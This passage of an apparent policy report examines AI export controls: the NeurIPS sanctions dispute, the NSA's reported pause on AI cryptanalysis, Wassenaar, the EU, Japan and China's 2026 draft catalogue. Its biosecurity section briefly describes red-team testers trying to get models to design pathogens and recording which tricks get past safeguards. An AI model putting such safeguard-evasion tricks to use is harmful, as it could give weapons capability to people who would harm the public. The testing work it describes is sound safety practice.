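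The correction came four days after the apparent ban emerged, but it did not end the dispute. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential state-backed body, had accused the NeurIPS organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges." In April, The Wire China (2026) found that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists. The episode had also strengthened calls in China for an AI research system independent of America.

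No official had asked NeurIPS for the broader rule. Its organizers misread a list, an easy mistake to make when applying too narrow a rule could be a crime. It is unclear how many Chinese researchers stayed away as a result, and CAST's response discouraged them as much as the rule did. If Chinese scientists move to their own conferences, American researchers will find it harder to follow their work, which would be a loss because Chinese laboratories now publish methods that American companies use.

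### Testing models for biological danger

Controls based on nationality can also hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons make it harder for companies to test whether their AI models could help someone make such weapons.

The testers try to get dangerous answers out of a model. They may ask it to design a pathogen's genetic sequence and write the accompanying laboratory protocol, or hold long conversations with it about weapons. They also record which tricks get past its safeguards. If a test succeeds, the company has a document that may contain unpublished information on how to produce a listed pathogen or toxin, such as Nipah virus or ricin. That information is technology under the EAR. If it concerns an agent modified for military use, it may be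 technical data under the ITAR, the State Department's stricter rules for weapons.

Many of the best biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or from the European Union. Showing a model's biosecurity results to a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office is a deemed export to Canada. The exclusions for open science rarely help, because companies keep such results confidential, for good reason. Having trained the model only on public data doesn't help either, since the model can combine public facts into something new.

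Permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its model, use only American testers or risk breaking the law. American testers may also be at legal risk, because the EAR forbid Americans to assist the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world, and no official guidance confirms that they may get a model to produce a weapon design for a safety test. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should be allowed.

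The EAR are less restrictive than the ITAR here, however. Under the EAR, companies can share certain biological technology without a licence with nationals of Australia Group members. The group's 43 members, which include most Western allies, cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The Canadian in Manhattan may therefore need no licence for information on ricin. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents, so sharing information on weaponizing anthrax with the same colleague would probably require authorization.

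Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the Commerce and State departments first issue guidance explaining which permissions testers can use. The guidance would also commit the departments to quick decisions by a fixed time and confirm that genuine testing does not count as helping to make a weapon. The departments would then create a narrow exception in each set of rules, so that approved organizations can work with foreign specialists without applying each time. The exceptions might cover only people from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records and periodic audits. The proposed changes would also apply to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which companies usually run alongside the biological ones.

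The legal problem seems real, but its size is uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify a company that cut a test short because of these rules. Their best evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing." OpenAI knows its own difficulties, but it also has an obvious interest in lighter rules. Both departments can already grant permissions that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A company that expects to test every new model could apply once, well in advance, although this would not help when it needs a new expert at short notice.

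The proposed exceptions would also have more effect under the ITAR than under the EAR. An EAR exception limited to low-risk countries would mostly cover people who already need no licence, while a specialist from China would still need one.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the present rules have the benefit of encouraging companies to test models before public release. A company may be responsible for an unlicensed export if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreigner. The exceptions they propose would preserve this incentive because the exceptions cover testers, not the public.

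### The cryptography findings of 2026

In other cases the government worries about the subject of the research as well as the nationality of the researchers. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly came to have this worry about encryption attacks that AI models had found.

AI companies had been publishing such work. In July, Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. But VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had also been telling the government privately that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption.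 The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

VandeHei reports that the administration then asked the companies to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, is more definite. It puts Anthropic's pause in October and Google's in November, and includes OpenAI among the companies that stopped at the NSA's request. The sources also said that the agency was considering further steps:

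- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work
- a first look for the NSA at any significant finding
- limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. The companies had reported the flaws to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They were also adding safeguards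 to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The companies did not mention a pause in the statement. They defended looking for weaknesses as good practice because it gives defenders time to act. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It could still have asked three companies to stop one line of work. The scope of any pause is unclear, since Anthropic published new research on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic may have finished that work earlier, or the pause may not have covered it.

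### Goldwasser's distinction

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, published a response to the wider dispute the day before the joint statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes cooperation between AI companies and security agencies and accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, but objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it.

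*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026), written for the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that limits on finding flaws could leave Americans more exposed. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about research into code-breaking.

Goldwasser's distinction answers part of the third claim. Researchers can withhold the details of an attack until defenders have replaced the vulnerable system, then publish. This suits cryptography because replacement systems exist. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, so withholding details for a few months could protect a good deal. It would not protect messages that a foreign agency has already recorded and could decrypt later.

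The distinction is imperfect because a finding can leak before anyone publishes it. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. If a company has not looked for an attack, it has no findings about that attack to steal. Even a careful announcement reveals to rivals that there is a weakness worth looking for.

Whether a pause helps therefore depends on how close the rivals are. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough because the estimates measure general ability in public models, while the American companies made their discoveries with unreleased ones. But if Chinese laboratories will soon be able to find the same flaws, a long pause would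 mostly delay the defenders. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Over several years this is very likely right, but a useful head start of a few months is still possible.

### The quarrel of the 1970s

The NSA had tried to hold back cryptographic research before. In 1977 Martin Hellman and students at Stanford were due to present work at a conference on public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineers' society running the conference, warning that such work might violate export law. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the warning as unofficial.

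The society went ahead. Some professors presented their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would defend them, and the government took no action. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that it had tried to suppress scholarly work. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) records that he cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

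The government had more power over patents. Under a 1951 law, it can forbid inventors to disclose inventions they have applied to patent. In 1978 it imposed such a secrecy order on George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. The same year, the NSA evaluated Carl Nicolai's patent application for a device that scrambled speech. An internal NSA history, quoted in Schneier (2021), shows that the agency's experts disagreed about whether to keep the device secret. Two divisions opposed secrecy, and one official said so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door." Inman, the NSA's director, chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested a secrecy order anyway. The government lifted both orders within months, after protests.

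Meyer's letter failed to stop a conference in the 1970s, but a request reportedly stopped three AI companies. This may be because the academics wanted to publish, had the support of university lawyers and needed little more than paper. AI companies in 2026 already keep much of their research secret and need the government's goodwill to release their products.

### Voluntary secrecy and licences

An export licence applies to a particular item going to a particular country or person. An American company that is refused a licence may still share the work with Americans, and it can usually avoid the requirement by publishing. A company that agrees to keep a finding secret withholds it from everybody, including American banks and universities that might want to check their own systems. But the company breaks no law if it changes its mind, and its agreement does not bind a competitor that makes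 the same discovery.

Voluntary secrecy is also harder to challenge than a licensing rule. A court can compare a rule's public text with the statute and the First Amendment, but a private request has no published criteria, and a company that complies has little to sue over. VandeHei compares the NSA's review of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime," though he thinks the agency handled the encryption findings sensibly. How voluntary such cooperation is depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and after June 2026 every AI company knew that the Commerce Department could restrict a model within hours.

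A promise of secrecy can also make research subject to export controls. Once researchers agree to restrict publication for national security reasons, their results no longer meet the definition of fundamental research, and unpublished technology for breaking encryption may well be on the control list. The company might then need a licence or an exception before a foreign cryptographer on its staff could read the findings. The NSA's clearance proposal could restrict access further. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers faced the prospect of the government classifying their own work, which would bar them from seeing it.

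## Other governments' rules and the limits of acting alone

American export law binds American suppliers and some foreign companies that use American technology, but it does not stop a Chinese or French developer from publishing its own model. This gap matters much more when the controlled item is a file than when it is a machine.

A single foreign supplier can remove the whole effect of an export control on a model, while each foreign supplier of a machine removes only part of it. Suppose the United States stopped the Ohio company from selling milling machines to India, and a Swiss factory made one just as good. The factory might build 300 machines a year and already have buyers for most of them. To supply India as well, it would need more workers, parts and floor space, so Indian companies would wait longer and pay more, and the American control would still have some effect. If the item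 were a model and a Swiss developer posted comparable weights on a public site, every company in India and Brazil could have a copy that afternoon.

A foreign model weakens an export control only if it is about as good as the controlled model, as with encryption products, and its users still need chips to run it. A rival that sells a hosted service can take on only as many customers as its servers can handle. Even so, a control on weights may stop working once a capable supplier not covered by it publishes its own, so governments have a strong reason to act together.

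### How the Wassenaar Arrangement decides

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main forum for joint controls on dual-use items. Its members added hacking tools to their control lists in 2013. The arrangement had 33 founding states in 1996 and has 42 members now, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of its secretariat. The current members include the United States, Russia, Japan, India and most European Union countries, but not China.

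A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement proposes a new entry for the control list, experts from the member states work on the wording during the year, and a plenary meeting in Vienna adopts it in December if nobody objects. Each state then decides for itself which exports to license, so two members with identical lists can reach opposite decisions about the same customer. Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, COCOM, was stricter because its members could veto one another's sales.

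The lists also contain general notes that matter more for AI than most of the entries. The General Software Note exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. Copyright does not count as a restriction, so an ordinary copyright notice does not bring a published model under control. A similar note exempts published technology and basic scientific research.

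The American rule on published items has nearly the same wording. As long as the notes stay as they are, no entry on the common lists can cover an open-weight model, however capable. Even if all 42 states agreed to control the most powerful models, the new entry would cover only weights that developers had kept private.

### Russia's veto and the way around it

Russia has vetoed several proposed additions to the lists, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The other members cannot easily remove Russia because they decide by consensus and, as WorldECR (2024) points out, Russia would not vote for its own removal. Russia also obstructs new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). If China applied, the members would all have to agree to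 admit it, and The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) cites a diplomat who expected them to disagree.

Russia's veto matters mostly for newer technologies, and the arrangement still makes routine updates to its control lists. In December 2025 the members updated entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic materials, and removed some underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

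Like-minded members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have begun to adopt matching controls in their own laws, a method that CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes. In September 2024, BIS rewarded this by creating a licence exception for exports of certain emerging technologies to countries with equivalent controls, so a country that adopts the same rules can buy them from American companies without individual licences. New Zealand introduced national controls on some electronics, computers and materials processing technology in October 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

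Export controls coordinated among allies work reasonably well for chipmaking equipment, because most of the companies that make the best of it are in a few allied countries. They would work poorly for AI models, because foreign customers would most likely turn to Chinese suppliers, and a Wassenaar list agreed without Russia would still not bind Chinese companies.

In early December 2026, none of these governments had a list entry in force for trained AI models. None of the changes that the Wassenaar chair named in 2025 concerned models, and the United States had just rescinded its entry. The lists have long included "neural computers", which are hardware designed to imitate neurons. Wassenaar members were due to meet again in December 2026.

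### The European Union

All EU countries share one list of dual-use items, Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, but national authorities issue the licences. Exporting includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically, or making it available that way to someone outside. Reading a controlled document aloud over the telephone can also count. If a company in Berlin puts controlled source code in a folder that its Nairobi office can open, the words "making available" suggest the company has exported the code even if nobody in Nairobi looks at it. BIS, by contrast, says potential access is not a release.

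The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule. A company in Paris can usually show controlled source code to a Brazilian employee there without a licence, although separate rules cover technical assistance with weapons.

The regulation also has a catch-all for unlisted surveillance tools that are specially designed to watch people covertly by monitoring or collecting data from computer and telephone systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities say that the tool may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter who discovers such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

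This could cover some AI products. A program that secretly tracks dissidents by analysing their messages probably fits the definition. The car park's vision model does not fit because nobody designed it for covert surveillance, even if a police force could adapt it.

Individual EU countries can add items to their national control lists, and the others may then require licences for the same items. This is supposed to stop exporters from shipping through a neighbour with looser rules. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports the latest collection of these lists, from July. The arrangement is quite fragmented, though. In Belgium, for example, Flanders and Wallonia each have their own decree, and a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) cites both.

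Because the EU copied most of its list from Wassenaar and similar groups, Russia's veto affected it directly. In January 2024, the European Commission suggested using its power to amend Annex I to add items that most members of those groups supported but a few had blocked, according to Mondaq. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's top trade official, wanted to move towards "one set of uniform EU controls", Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The Commission added blocked items in the 2025 update, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

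The next update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* summarizes the additions, which include equipment for the most advanced chip lithography, more kinds of integrated circuit, high-temperature materials and certain information security libraries. The update did not add AI models, although CEPA had reported in 2024 that the Commission saw "sensitive and immediate risks" in AI and was finishing an assessment of whether to impose export controls. In 2026 the EU regulated models mainly through the AI Act, which covers their sale and use inside Europe.

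### Japan and Britain

Japan differs from the United States mainly in whom it counts as foreign. Its law controls transfers of listed technology to non-residents, and a foreigner who works in Japan normally counts as a resident. Since May 2022, companies have also needed permission to share such technology with residents under strong foreign influence, including people who get a quarter or more of their income from a foreign government. A Chinese engineer working in Tokyo with no such ties can therefore see technology that would require a licence for the same engineer in San Francisco. A company may need permission to share that technology with a Japanese citizen who is paid by a foreign government.

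The Japanese test is closer to the real worry that someone will pass the technology to another government, but an employer can check a person's passport more easily than their outside income. Britain does some of this screening earlier by vetting many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they get a visa. According to Hamamoto's *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain*, both countries have also changed their controls to get around the stalemate in Wassenaar.

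### China and the TikTok algorithm

China, usually discussed as a target of export controls, has restricted its own exports of AI technology since 2020. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) describes the two parts of its control list. Companies may not export technologies in the first part. To export those in the second, they need permission, including preliminary approval before they start serious negotiations with a foreign buyer.

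In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. Two weeks later, the Chinese government revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. The restricted part now included technology for recommending content to individual users by analysing their data, and several AI interface technologies, such as speech recognition. ByteDance promised to comply. The new entry gave Beijing a say over the export of the recommendation algorithm, which was much of what a buyer would be paying for, but it did not forbid the sale.

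ByteDance did not sell in 2020, partly because of the catalogue, but also because American courts blocked parts of Trump's orders and the next administration dropped them. The entry's effect is clearer in the deal that followed a 2024 American law requiring a sale or a ban, where it helped turn a sale into something closer to a licence. In September 2025 a Chinese official said the two governments had agreed on a framework that included licensing the algorithm. The new American joint venture, whose deal closed in January 2026, retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and ByteDance keeps a stake of just under 20 percent.

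This is one of the few cases where an export control on an algorithm plainly gave a government something it wanted. The conditions were unusually good, since the algorithm was secret, its owner was a large company in China, and the buyers wanted a lawful business, which a stolen copy would not have given them. The control gave Beijing bargaining power but not a technical lead, because American companies such as Meta and YouTube had good recommendation systems of their own.

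China cut its catalogue of controlled technologies from 164 entries to 134 in December 2023 but kept the entry on recommendations. It added battery technology in July 2025. The government has also watched people and companies that might leave. Officials reportedly told leading AI researchers in early 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026, the commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore.

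In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed much broader limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, including restrictions on foreign access to their most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reported that officials also considered making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who could fund AI start-ups.

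### China's draft of October 2026

A milder proposal followed on 16 October. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry, proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It would restrict models with certain world-leading abilities and models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, adds that China would ban technology for generating malicious code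 with AI but only restrict AI tools that help people find software flaws.

A limit on parameters restricts different models from the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The trillion-parameter Model B, which exceeded the American threshold, would be too small for the Chinese one. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would be restricted in China, even though its training takes only 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the American threshold. An official can count parameters by inspecting the finished file, which is simpler than auditing a training run. But a developer can stay under the size limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, although the separate test of ability might still cover the model.

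The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained which ways of going abroad would count as exporting a restricted model. The table compares that explanation with the American position after BIS rescinded its entry on model weights.

| What the developer does | China's draft | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls | Normally no licence, but Commerce required one from Anthropic in June |
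| Installs the weights on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Usually no licence, except for restricted customers, countries and uses |
| Runs the weights on its own cloud servers abroad | Almost automatic licence | Usually no licence, with the same exceptions |
| Publishes the weights | Almost automatic licence | No licence |

China would therefore not restrict foreign access to hosted models, which the United States did in June. Chinese developers could keep selling that access while the government monitored where the weights went. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

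Publishing a new restricted model would still require an application, even if approval were almost immediate. Officials would learn of each release beforehand and could presumably delay one without writing a new rule. This makes the supply of free Chinese models somewhat less certain than it looks. Stanford HAI had already warned that government support for open models might not continue.

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the notice, including exports already under way that day. Registration also applies when the owner of a technology in China, or whoever controls that owner, becomes foreign. A start-up that sells itself to an American company could therefore have to register even if it sends no files abroad.

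The process seems quick so far. Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them overseas, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), though neither company immediately confirmed it. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after registration began, so the new procedure has not stopped large releases.

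### Reactions to the June shutdown

Foreign developers used the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to advertise their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and promised customers access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

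Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model within two days of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser think none of this was a coincidence. They are probably right about the advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained overnight, so the shutdown can hardly have caused these projects. They also mention Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates, but both already used Alibaba's Qwen as a base in 2025.

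Rio's model also uses Qwen. Like "domestic AI" in many other places, it is locally controlled but built on a model developed elsewhere. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off the city's copy. But training a comparable model from scratch would cost far more than a city can spend, so Rio depends on Alibaba or another open developer for a better base model. The next large Qwen may need a Chinese licence before Rio can download it.

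How good the substitutes were in June depended on the task. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, judged GLM-5.2 almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. The British tests were less favourable. A company that used Fable to summarize contracts could probably have switched with little loss, but a security team that needed the best available model would have noticed the difference.

### Influence or a lead

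Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying access reduces American influence, because customers learn to look elsewhere when a supplier can disappear overnight. They point to OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open models' share of its traffic rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* adds that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers had made more than 200,000 models from Qwen.

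These figures show that Chinese models are popular with developers, but they do not show that denying access to US models caused this. Before June 2026, when most of the growth occurred, anyone in Brazil or Japan could use Claude. Low prices also explain much of the growth. OpenRouter's data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Just Security concedes that downloads may not lead to products or revenue.

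Supporters of denial can answer that influence matters little if the rival catches up. AsiaOne's report credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap narrowed while those controls were in force. Both claims could be true, since the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

Chinese developers had free access to Meta's models and still built better ones, although the chip controls may have convinced them that they could not rely on American suppliers. Their progress weakens the older argument that supplying a rival keeps it dependent. CEPA reported a version of this argument, that Chinese companies would invest less in their own models if they could use Western open ones.

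The case for denying access is much stronger for chips than for models. Huawei's output is a few percent of Nvidia's, so a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips has to make do with fewer or worse ones, but a Japanese company that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day. Anthropic already refused to sell to China, so it lost no lawful Chinese customers because of the June order. Cutting off Canada and Japan, however, lost goodwill without directly holding back a rival. Checking customers more carefully would address the risk of borrowed accounts with less harm.

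The United States also has a programme to promote AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote the export of complete American AI systems, including chips, data centres, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose packages for foreign customers, and the government can support the proposals it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One of the programme's stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

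The packages still have to comply with export controls, which the same department administers. A foreign ministry that had bought one built around Fable 5 would have lost its model in June, no matter how friendly its government was. Loans do not prevent such a cut-off. Commerce could promise partners notice and a transition period before any cut-off, or companies could build packages around an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, which the US government could not switch off by sending a letter.
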